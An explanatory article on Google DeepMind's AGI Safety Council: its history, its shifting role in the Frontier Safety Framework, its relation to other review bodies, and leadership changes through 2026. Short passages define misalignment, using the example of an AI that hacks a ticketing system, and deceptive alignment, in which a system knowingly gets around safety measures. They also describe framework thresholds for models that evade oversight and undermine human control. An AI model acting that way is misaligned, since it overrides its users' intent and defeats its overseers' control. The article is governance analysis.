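# Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council

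## How the council came about and who sits on it (up to April 2024)

The AGI Safety Council is an internal body at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, that deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Shane Legg, who co-founded the laboratory and is its Chief AGI Scientist, leads it. Google DeepMind has described the council only in a job advertisement, a few sentences on its website and short passages in its safety documents. No founding date or list of members has been found.

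Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, published on the company's website on 2 April 2025, that the council "analyzes AGI risk and best practices, making recommendations on safety measures". Legg was one of the four authors. On its undated *Responsibility & Safety* page, Google DeepMind describes the council's purpose more broadly, saying it works "to safeguard our processes, systems and research against extreme risks" that powerful AGI systems could bring in the future.

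### Shane Legg and artificial general intelligence

Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Legg had been chief scientist from the start. He became Chief AGI Scientist after the merger, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. He still held that title in September 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times.

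AGI, the term in his title, is also the council's subject. Dragan and colleagues define it as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Legg gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a similar definition in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, describing AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do, and possibly more. To recognise one, he said, researchers would compare the machine with people on every test in a very broad cognitive suite. If it passed, they would look for anything that people can typically do and it cannot. If they tried hard and found nothing, Legg would accept that AGI had probably arrived.

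In September 2026, Shane Legg, who leads the council, disagreed with executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia who had announced that AGI had arrived. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The council's declared subject is therefore a kind of system that he thinks nobody has built yet. The council also has a part in decisions about current models through the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's protocols for severe risks from its most capable systems.

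Legg told TIME that he first made this forecast more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took it seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano. In his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", he tried to define intelligence mathematically as the ability to perform well across many different tasks and environments.

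Safety was part of Legg's job at DeepMind well before the council appeared. As chief scientist he supervised recruitment, helped decide the company's focus and led its AI safety work, according to a 2017 account cited in the Wikipedia article *Shane Legg*. TIME credits him with leading the AGI technical safety team, which works on making powerful systems behave as their creators intend. In 2023 he estimated a 70% chance that he and others would solve this problem by 2028.

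Legg's views bear on what a council under him might care about, though the council need not share them. He told Patel that containing or limiting a highly capable system is probably a losing strategy, and that developers have to make it ethical from the start. He argued that such a system needs a good model of the world, a good understanding of people and ethics, and reliable step-by-step reasoning that it applies to its options before acting. Patel objected that a system could understand the effects of its actions and still care about the wrong ones. Legg answered that developers must also tell the system which values to follow.

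### Earlier oversight bodies

Talk of a special oversight body for DeepMind goes back to January 2014, when the press reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of its deal to buy the company. Google said little about the board afterwards and did not announce who sat on it.

Much more is on record about the Responsibility and Safety Council, the company's older internal review group. Google DeepMind (2023) described it in October 2023, in a written response to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. By then the group had held regular review meetings for more than five years, so it began in 2018 or earlier. Its task is to help uphold Google's AI Principles, the rules by which Google judges its own AI work. The first version, issued in 2018, listed seven objectives, including social benefit, testing for safety and accountability to people. It also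 named four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

In 2023, Google DeepMind described how its reviews worked. When researchers proposed to build or update a model, a staff group called the Responsible Development and Innovation team checked whether it might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, that team and the model's developers carried out a standardised Ethics and Safety Assessment, which they updated as development went on. The Responsibility and Safety Council used the assessment and test results to recommend whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the model, and on what conditions. Its members were a rotating set of senior leaders, chosen to represent different teams and functions. Google, the parent company, had a separate council with a similar name, the Responsible AI Council, which included senior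 executives and handled novel and high-risk issues.

By April 2025, Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, then Senior Director of Responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The company's undated page lists King as Vice President, Responsibility. The council's work has stayed much the same. In a December 2025 post about its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the council monitors emerging risk and reviews ethics and safety assessments.

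### The first dated mention

Google DeepMind did not mention an AGI Safety Council in its October 2023 response, but much of the document was about the kind of risk that the council later took up. It warned that future models might conduct cyber attacks, manipulate people or help to develop weapons. It said that malicious users could exploit these abilities, and that models might also cause unintended harm because of "failures of alignment". Google DeepMind was building tests for dangerous capabilities in four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and models' ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help.

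The company also outlined a scheme, which it was still exploring, that included an expert committee. Before training a frontier model, staff would place it in a risk category by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models. Each category would have its own safeguards. During training, staff would check that the model was not performing far better than projected. After training, a team that wanted lighter safeguards could submit its model to the committee, which would weigh test results and other evidence and could change the category. It is unclear whether the AGI Safety Council grew out of this proposal, because Google DeepMind did not give the committee a name or a chair and did not mention the idea in its later descriptions of the council.

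The omission is weak evidence about when the council began. Google DeepMind had good reason to list its oversight bodies for a government that was asking about safety, so it would probably have mentioned a council that was already operating. But it could easily have left out one that had only just formed or that met informally.

The earliest dated mention found so far came about half a year later, in a Google DeepMind job advertisement for an *AGI Safety Manager* in London, on the Responsible Development and Innovation team. The fullest copy is on the job board Built In. A shorter copy on another board, Terra.do, has the same title and gives the closing date as Monday 6 May at 6pm. Since the merger created Google DeepMind in 2023, 6 May has fallen on a Monday only in 2024, so the advertisement dates from that spring. The company's own posting has not been found, but a third board has the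 same key sentences from Google DeepMind, and three matching copies make it very likely that the wording is the company's.

Google DeepMind described the council there as "concerned with extreme risk from AGI, whether from misalignment, misuse, or structural risks". It did not explain the three terms. Dragan and colleagues defined two of them a year later:

- Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system for harmful purposes, such as a cyber attack.
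- Misalignment is an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from what humans intended. Their example is a system that someone asks to book cinema tickets and that hacks into the ticketing system to get seats already taken. In the more worrying version, which they call deceptive alignment, the system is aware that its goals conflict with its instructions and deliberately tries to get around the safety measures that people have put in place.

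Dragan and colleagues also mention structural risks but do not define them. The term usually refers to harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single person intended the harm and correcting any one system would not have prevented it. A common example is a race in which companies cut back on safety testing because their rivals do. Structural risks are an ambitious subject for an internal committee, because a company has much less control over its competitors than over its own models.

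Dragan and colleagues also list a fourth kind of risk, accidents, which Google DeepMind had left out of the council's scope in 2024. Google DeepMind may have chosen to leave accidents to others, or the job advertisement describing the scope may have been too short to mention them.

### A council with no staff of its own

The new manager would run the council's operation and produce analyses and reports to "inform decision making". Google DeepMind did not specify whose decisions these were, so the council could have been making them itself or advising the people who did. In its April 2025 post, the company describes the council as "making recommendations", which suggests an advisory role, at least at that date.

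The manager's other duties were very broad for one person. The manager was to research open questions in AGI safety, write reports and case studies, and lead "AGI safety reviews of relevant projects" together with the teams running them. The manager would also liaise between the council and the project teams, working closely with the groups responsible for scalable alignment (keeping models to human intentions as they grow more capable), for frontier safety and governance, and for the safety of Gemini, Google's main family of models. The job also included working with outside partners on testing risks and benefits, and writing down best practices.

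The post was "the first operational hire supporting the AGI Safety Council", and whoever took it would "help define the role and the mode of operation of the committee". So in spring 2024 the council had a name and a subject, but its way of working was still open and Google DeepMind had not yet recruited anyone to run it. Candidates should be comfortable with ambiguity and happy to offer "good enough" solutions to open-ended problems. Experience of governance processes was an advantage but not a requirement. The Responsibility and Safety Council, by comparison, had met regularly for more than five years and had a standard form of assessment.

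Existing employees may have supported the council part-time before the company advertised the job, and the council could have met often without fixed procedures. But the passage makes it hard to believe that the council was already reviewing projects routinely, because the person who was to lead those reviews had not yet arrived. Built In took down its copy of the advertisement in November 2024, and there is no record of whom the company hired, if anyone.

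Legg's background was in technical safety research, but the company put the new manager post in the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which prepared assessments for the Responsibility and Safety Council. The AGI Safety Council therefore began by using the older council's staff arrangements. This probably helped the two councils coordinate, but it also left the AGI Safety Council without a staff separate from the company's ordinary review process.

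### Membership

Legg is the only person Google DeepMind has named as a council member. Dragan and colleagues mention nobody else, and neither does Google DeepMind on its undated page, whose text was the same in November 2026. Nobody else is known to have claimed a seat in a staff biography, interview or forum post.

Google DeepMind also answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which an outside panel graded eight AI companies on safety. In its answers to the questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, the company named neither the council nor any of its members. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C- for governance and accountability, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company establish clear relationships among its internal governance bodies.

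The available evidence does not show that Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Four Flynn, Ibrahim or King sit on the AGI Safety Council. Dragan, Shah and Flynn wrote the April 2025 post about it with Legg, and Ibrahim and King co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which works closely with Legg's. The company said in 2023 that seats on the Responsibility and Safety Council rotate among senior leaders from across its teams. No comparable statement about the AGI Safety Council has come to light, so its size, how its members are chosen and whether any come from outside Google are unknown.

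## The council's part in the Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024 to August 2025)

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eleven days after applications closed for the job of running the AGI Safety Council. That version did not mention the council. In version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, the company named the council among the bodies that could approve its plans for a model with potentially dangerous capabilities. It also assigned the council to review how staff were applying the framework.

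### How the framework works

The framework starts from Critical Capability Levels. Each one describes what a model without safeguards would have to be able to do to pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a field such as biology or hacking, and then the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. At Cyber Uplift Level 1, one of the levels for hacking, a model could help enough with high-impact cyber attacks to cut their cost to a tenth or less of what it would be with the AI tools of 2024.

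Staff run early-warning evaluations to learn that a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level before it gets there. These evaluations have a lower pass mark, called the alert threshold. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute (a measure that combines model size, training data and better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A model was meant to reach the alert threshold at least one such interval before a Critical Capability Level. In version 2.0 the company dropped both figures. It intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and might move the threshold if progress sped up.

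When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how near it is to the Critical Capability Level, consulting outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans would combine security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) with deployment measures such as filters and monitoring for misuse.

If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, staff must also write a safety case. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's post accompanying version 2.0, defines this as "an assessable argument" that the safeguards have reduced the model's severe risks to an acceptable level. The company can release the model generally only if a governance body approves the case. General release here means that the model is open to the public, for production use, without significant restrictions on users or uses.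 Under this wording, the company could offer a model to a restricted group before anyone had approved the safety case.

### Who decides under each version

| Decision | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a response plan | Nobody named | Three councils given as examples, including the AGI Safety Council |
| Judging a safety case | Nobody named | An unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body" |
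| Reviewing how staff apply the framework | Nobody named | AGI Safety Council, "periodically" |
| Holding back a model | The company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols | A response plan "may involve" a hold |

In version 1.0 the company wrote only that "we will formulate a response plan". It was also exploring ways of "alerting relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met a threshold, but that passage concerns outside authorities and experts. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models", which may be why the company put off the question of approval. The AGI Safety Council was also hardly ready to handle approvals, since the company was still recruiting the council's first operational employee.

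Critics noted that version 1.0 committed the company to little. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the company often used the word "aim" but never "commit". It also objected that no test result led to any particular safety measure and that nobody outside the company could hold it to account. The lack of a named decision-maker inside the company made this worse, because even a well-designed test achieves little if nobody is responsible for acting on the result.

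The company filled part of that gap in February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0, requires response plans for Google models to be "reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The three councils are examples, and "and/or" allows one of them to act without the others, so the company could send every plan to the Responsibility and Safety Council and comply without the AGI Safety Council's approval. The company did not explain who picks the appropriate body for a given plan.

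The company gave the AGI Safety Council alone the task of reviewing the framework's implementation. It did not specify how often the reviews would take place, who would receive the results, or whether the council could order changes, and it did not promise to publish the results. The company can adjust alert thresholds and recommended security levels, and it warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other AI developers adopt similar ones. If staff used this flexibility to relax the rules, the council's review would be the only named internal check that covers the whole framework.

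This review is not very independent. Legg was among the leaders credited with version 1.0 and contributed to version 2.0. Helen King, who co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, helped lead the work on both. The heads of the two councils helped write rules that their councils might later apply. This is fairly common inside a company and means the reviewers know the rules well, but it also makes them less likely to find fault with the rules themselves.

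Under version 1.0, if a model reached its early-warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests, to make sure the model did not cross a Critical Capability Level unprotected. Version 2.0 weakened this wording, saying that a response plan "may involve" a pause if the available safeguards are not enough. But because the pause is now part of the response plan, whoever approves the plan also has a say in whether to pause. On paper, this is the greatest power the AGI Safety Council could hold under the framework, though it shares that power with at least two other bodies.

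Google DeepMind did not present any of this as important news. Its February post lists three key updates, on security levels, deployment safeguards and deceptive alignment, and leaves out the new governance passage. In Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), King and Tom Lue, its general counsel and head of governance, spoke for the company, not Legg. The company also wrote that it had already built the framework into its governance of models such as Gemini 2.0, so the passage may describe an arrangement that had developed over the previous months.

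Other companies gave particular bodies more clearly defined roles. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Google DeepMind's sentence with Anthropic's plan to escalate high-risk cases to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, and with OpenAI's use of a Safety Advisory Group to evaluate models.

### A worked case: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most advanced model in the spring of 2025, was the first to reach the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Version 2.0 of the framework applied throughout; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates the next version to 22 September 2025.

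Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, the developer's report on a model's tests and limits. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), critics considered this a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The main source on the decisions is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which the company updated on 9 May to cover both the March model and a revised one from early May.

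The process began when staff tested the March model on new hacking challenges that covered four skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" meant the level of an experienced security professional. Google DeepMind did not name the team that ran these tests.

The company concluded from the results that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level. It thought a revision in the next few months might reach that level. The company did not publish the score required to reach the threshold or say who made the judgement. In August it gave a little more detail, explaining that cybersecurity experts look at the scores and at individual test runs before they decide whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level.

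The next step was a response plan. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "putting in place" a plan to test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. It mentioned no hold on deployment or development. The AGI Safety Council's involvement should be clearest at this step, because version 2.0 required a governance body to approve the plan and gave the council as the first example. But the company did not say in the updated card which body approved the plan, or whether any had done so yet. The March model had been public for about six weeks by the time of that card, and version 2.0 sets no deadline for approving a plan.

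The model did not need a safety case because it had not reached a Critical Capability Level. In its July technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company reported the same result for all its risk areas.

For the release decision, the company did name a body. The Responsibility and Safety Council had given feedback during development, and it then looked at further test data and "made release decisions". Google DeepMind described it in the card as its "internal governance body" and did not mention the AGI Safety Council at all. (By February 2026, in Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026*, the approval of model releases belonged to a Launch Review forum.)

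Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, records a new alert threshold for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 built for harder reasoning. The threshold concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The relevant Critical Capability Level describes a model that could help a poorly resourced attacker enough to substantially increase their ability to cause a mass casualty event. Eight internal and seven outside experts tested Deep Think on specific attack scenarios and estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages of an attack.

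Because Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the Critical Capability Level, it added safeguards that block dangerous answers, set up monitoring with human review of flagged conversations, and wrote a safety case. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. At least for this model, then, Google DeepMind treated the council as the "appropriate corporate governance body" that version 2.0 of the framework left unnamed.

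A council on extreme risk would have had a more obvious reason to be involved in Deep Think than in any of the company's earlier releases. The possible harm was mass death through deliberate misuse, and the 2024 job advertisement included misuse in the council's scope. The council may be absent because it deals with AGI, which Deep Think was not. It may also have given advice that was left out of the model card, which is only a summary. Either way, the two cards are good evidence that the Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions in 2025. They are weaker evidence about who approved response plans, because the company did not name an approving body for those in either card.

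### The paper and the post of April 2025

Between the publication of version 2.0 and the Deep Think release, Google DeepMind set out its wider thinking on AGI risk in a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), published together with the post in which Dragan and colleagues described the council. Shah, Irpan and colleagues sort severe risks into the same four kinds as the post: misuse, misalignment, structural risks, and mistakes, which the post calls "accidents" and in which the system does not know that it will cause harm. They base their plans on four assumptions: that nothing fundamental limits AI to human-level ability, that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that AI could speed up its own development by automating research, and that progress will be roughly continuous, without large sudden jumps in ability from small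 increases in computing power or research effort.

The alert thresholds depend on the assumption that abilities improve continuously, as Google DeepMind acknowledged in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If abilities jumped between rounds of tests, a model could go from below the alert threshold to above the Critical Capability Level without warning. Neither the AGI Safety Council nor any other council would then receive a response plan until the dangerous model already existed. The company tries to guard against this by running extra tests when it sees or expects an unusual jump, as it did with Deep Think.

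Legg is one of the paper's 30 authors, but the council he leads does not appear in its abstract, its planning assumptions or its outline of the four risks. That is not very surprising in a technical paper. Shah and colleagues call technical work "only half of the picture" and say it needs effective governance alongside it. The company briefly described that governance in the post.

The paper helps to explain why a body on extreme risk might leave out accidents, as the 2024 job advertisement did. Shah and colleagues say that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. They also set structural risks aside, because these often call for new norms or institutions that one developer cannot create. The council's scope in 2024 did include structural risks, but the company's main technical plan offers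 little direct help with them. Version 2.0 of the framework offers little either, since it mainly addresses misuse, with an exploratory section on deceptive alignment. Legg looked partly to regulation, telling Axios in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* that AGI "can and should be regulated".

### How the two councils divide the work

Broadly, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the company's work in general, while the AGI Safety Council specialises in extreme risks from AGI.

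It is unclear whether the two councils evaluate AGI projects jointly. Dragan and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the AGI Safety Council works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council "to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations" against the AI Principles, which suggests that they do. On its undated responsibility page, Google DeepMind assigns the evaluation to the Responsibility and Safety Council and says the AGI Safety Council works with it to "safeguard" the company against extreme future risks. A team with an AGI project might therefore need to satisfy both councils, or only the Responsibility and Safety Council after it had taken advice from the AGI Safety Council.

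It is also unclear which projects count as AGI research. A project on deceptive alignment obviously would. A new Gemini model is both a current product and a step towards more general systems, and some of its abilities may already be close to a Critical Capability Level. The company has not published a rule for such cases. One workable rule would be to give present models to the Responsibility and Safety Council and future risks to the AGI Safety Council. The 2025 model cards fit that rule, but version 2.0 does not, because it allows the AGI Safety Council to approve plans for models that the company has released or is about to release.

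Google DeepMind also has not explained what happens if the two councils disagree. If Legg's council wanted to hold back a model but the Responsibility and Safety Council considered the safeguards adequate, the latter's approval could be enough under version 2.0. The Trust & Compliance Council might settle the matter, since it belongs to Google rather than Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind gave it no such role in the framework. A disagreement would probably go to senior management, where Legg, as a co-founder, would have considerable influence whatever the formal rules.

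### Advice or approval

In February 2025 the company wrote that the AGI Safety Council could approve response plans, but in April it wrote that the council makes recommendations. The council's role is unlikely to have changed in those two months, because version 2.0 of the framework stayed in force until September.

The simplest way to reconcile the two statements is that the council both gives advice and approves plans. It would normally study risks and advise, and would approve a plan only when a model reached an alert threshold and the company chose to send the plan to the council. The Responsibility and Safety Council shows that one body can combine these roles. In 2023 Google DeepMind described that council as recommending whether to release a model. According to the 2025 cards, it gave "feedback and guidance" during development and then made the release decisions.

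Alternatively, the councils may divide reviewing and approving between them. The sentence in version 2.0 covers all three councils at once, so the AGI Safety Council could review a plan and give its opinion while another council approves it. This would fit the word "recommendations" in the April post and the prominence of the Responsibility and Safety Council in the model cards. It fits the wording of version 2.0 a little less well, because the sentence most naturally means that any of the three councils could do both.

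Another possibility is that the council never used its power of approval. The company may have listed every body that might plausibly be involved, to keep its options open, and then sent the plans to the council that already handled releases. The model cards are compatible with this too. A published response plan naming the body that approved it would do much to settle the question, but none from this period has been found.

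## New review bodies and new leadership (September 2025 to December 2026)

Google DeepMind dropped the AGI Safety Council from its Frontier Safety Framework in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, less than eight months after adding it. In that version and in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, the company names no council and leaves the main decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. Google has since described two other bodies: a forum that approves model releases and a council that advises on AGI. Google DeepMind also has a new head.

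### The wording of versions 3.0 and 3.1

Under version 2.0, the AGI Safety Council was one of three councils that could approve a response plan, and it alone was responsible for reviewing how staff applied the framework. Version 3.0 removed both roles. Staff still draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, but the company no longer requires a governance body to approve it.

The company now assesses at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the results. The AGI Safety Council could well be one of them. A yearly minimum is firmer than the "periodically" of version 2.0, but outsiders can no longer tell who reviews the framework.

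Version 3.0 is stricter about releases than version 2.0, which required an approved safety case only before general release and so allowed a restricted release first. Under version 3.0, a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level for misuse cannot go to anyone outside Google until the governance function finds the safety case adequate. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, the rule also covers large-scale use inside the company. The members of the governance function can therefore block a release.

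In version 3.1, Google DeepMind gave this unnamed governance function more to do. The company added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Version 3.0 included a nearly identical threshold, but only as an illustration, with no rule about when the risk was acceptable. Now the governance function must judge the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk work, such as automating AI research.

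This is misalignment risk, which was part of the AGI Safety Council's scope in 2024. The company was setting binding procedures for that risk, so this would have been an obvious place to mention the council.

Another change allows the response plan to include updating the alert threshold if the company judges that a model's risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from a Critical Capability Level. There can be good technical reasons for this, for example when a test turns out to be easier than its designers thought. But because response plans no longer need a governance body's approval, staff could respond to an early warning just by changing the threshold.

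Version 3.1 also adds a one-paragraph section on governance and accountability. In it, the company calls its internal governance structure "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has clearly defined who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks. The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems, but names no committees or job titles.

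### The Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council

Google had been more specific in its *Progress Report* (2026), published two months earlier, in February, as part of a series on responsible AI. The report says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews model launches and "approves model releases". Google reviews applications built on those models separately, partly through other forums for particular kinds of application.

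The company also describes an Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI. Its topics include technical safety and security, spreading the benefits of AGI, supporting ambitious scientific projects and working towards national and international standards.

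Google mentions neither the AGI Safety Council nor the Responsibility and Safety Council in the report. This is odd, because the report's passage on preparing for AGI links to the April 2025 post in which Dragan and colleagues described both. Google DeepMind still described the two councils on a page of its website in March 2026, and the text had not changed by November. That page contains nothing about the Launch Review forum or the AGI Futures Council.

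| Body | What the company says it does | Who sits on it | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Analyses AGI risk, recommends safety measures and helps protect against extreme future risks | Shane Legg leads it; no other members named | Advises; could approve response plans under version 2.0 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King co-chair it; senior leaders rotated through it in 2023 | Advises teams; made release decisions in 2025 |
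| Launch Review forum | Reviews model launches | Not published | Decides on model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Gives views on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors; no names given | Advises the board and management |

The Launch Review forum has the power that the Responsibility and Safety Council used for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. It may be a new body, or a new name for the meeting at which the older council made those decisions. Google's account of Gemini 3 does little to clarify this, because its summary of the case does not say who judged the model safe. The company tested the model against its Critical Capability Levels, brought in outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and published a safety report explaining why it "ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

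The AGI Futures Council is closer to Legg's council in subject. Legg's council could work out technical advice inside the laboratory while the AGI Futures Council takes the larger questions to the board, but nothing Google has published connects the two. The AGI Futures Council is less likely to have replaced the AGI Safety Council, since the laboratory kept the older council on its website for at least nine months after the February report. That is only modest evidence, because companies often leave old text on their websites.

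Google may have left Legg's AGI Safety Council out of its account of how releases are approved simply because the council has no formal part in approving them. The report covers the whole company, so it could also have had room only for the main bodies, but that explanation is less convincing because Google did include a forum from inside Google DeepMind.

Google's report summarises a December 2025 study by its researchers on how AGI might emerge from a network of specialised AI agents, none of them an AGI alone. The study recommended safeguards for the whole network, such as controlled markets for agents and circuit breakers that stop a failure from spreading. A release forum that approves one model at a time could easily miss this kind of danger. Addressing it would suit a council concerned with structural risks, though Google does not assign that work to any body.

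### Criticism of the governance section

A researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, reviewed the new framework in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The review is mostly favourable. The researcher welcomes the Tracked Capability Levels and stronger protection of model weights against theft by insiders, and considers version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement". But the researcher calls the governance section thin, because the company does not assign decisions to particular people or bodies, describe how staff escalate a problem, name anyone with the power to stop a release, or explain how it settles disagreements between teams.

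Google's February report partly answers the question about blocking a deployment, since a forum that approves releases can presumably refuse them. But Google DeepMind did not mention the forum in version 3.1, so it is unclear whether the forum is the "appropriate governance function" that judges safety cases. The question about disagreements matters most for Legg's council because, if the council only gives advice, its influence depends on what happens when a team wants to ignore it. The Future of Life Institute had raised a similar concern in 2025.

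The GovAI author also criticises the lack of outside accountability. Google DeepMind says it may involve external experts but does not commit to when it would do so or what they would see. Anthropic has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI had also named particular bodies in their earlier safety plans.

Google DeepMind's best defence is flexibility, because if version 3.0 had named the Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that approves releases, the text might have been out of date within five months. Google also relies on testing, safeguards, launch review and monitoring after release, so that no single committee has to catch every problem. Naming a committee also does not guarantee that it does anything. Version 2.0 named the AGI Safety Council, but there is still no published case of the council approving a plan.

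These are fair points, but they do not explain why the company must withhold the names. It could leave the framework general and state in each model card which body approved the release, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several layers of review also make it more important to know who makes the final decision, because the layers can reach different conclusions about the same model.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

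On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told employees that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continue to lead the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president of Google DeepMind. He oversees Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

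Neither memo mentions the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, Legg, Ibrahim or King. No public document has been found that shows who the AGI Safety Council reported to before the change or who it reports to now. The best evidence that Ibrahim and King still co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council is the company's web page, which listed them in both March and November.

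The change probably still matters to the AGI Safety Council. While Hassabis ran the laboratory, Legg could take a worry about a model to a fellow founder who had the authority to act on it. Now that Hassabis has handed over day-to-day operations, Legg would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu, who is also responsible for releasing Gemini models. Legg may have lost less influence over long-term questions, because Hassabis still advises the laboratory's leaders and works with Pichai on AGI strategy.

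Kavukcuoglu took over at a time of heavy commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, according to Nolan's 2026 Fortune article *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu wrote that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed and that the laboratory must work with "absolute intention and velocity". Whether a council can insist on a delay matters most when a model is already late, because safety advice is hardest to follow then.

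Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The GovAI author noticed that the company calls itself "Google" in version 3.1 of the framework, where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". This slightly supports the engineers' account, although the change could also be legal drafting. If the parent company is taking more responsibility for safety decisions, a council inside the laboratory may have less influence.

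Google had also changed the AI Principles that the Responsibility and Safety Council uses to judge projects, removing its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June, saying that months of arguing against the deal internally had achieved nothing. He had even tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Nolan's account of the dispute does not mention either council.

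The deal may have been outside the AGI Safety Council's remit, since it concerned existing models and a government customer. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates collaborations, seems a more natural reviewer. But with the pledge on weapons gone, that council would have had much weaker grounds to object under the AI Principles.

### The DeepMind Institute

In September 2026, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. They are its three directors, and Legg is also managing editor. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the essays do not represent Google's official view.

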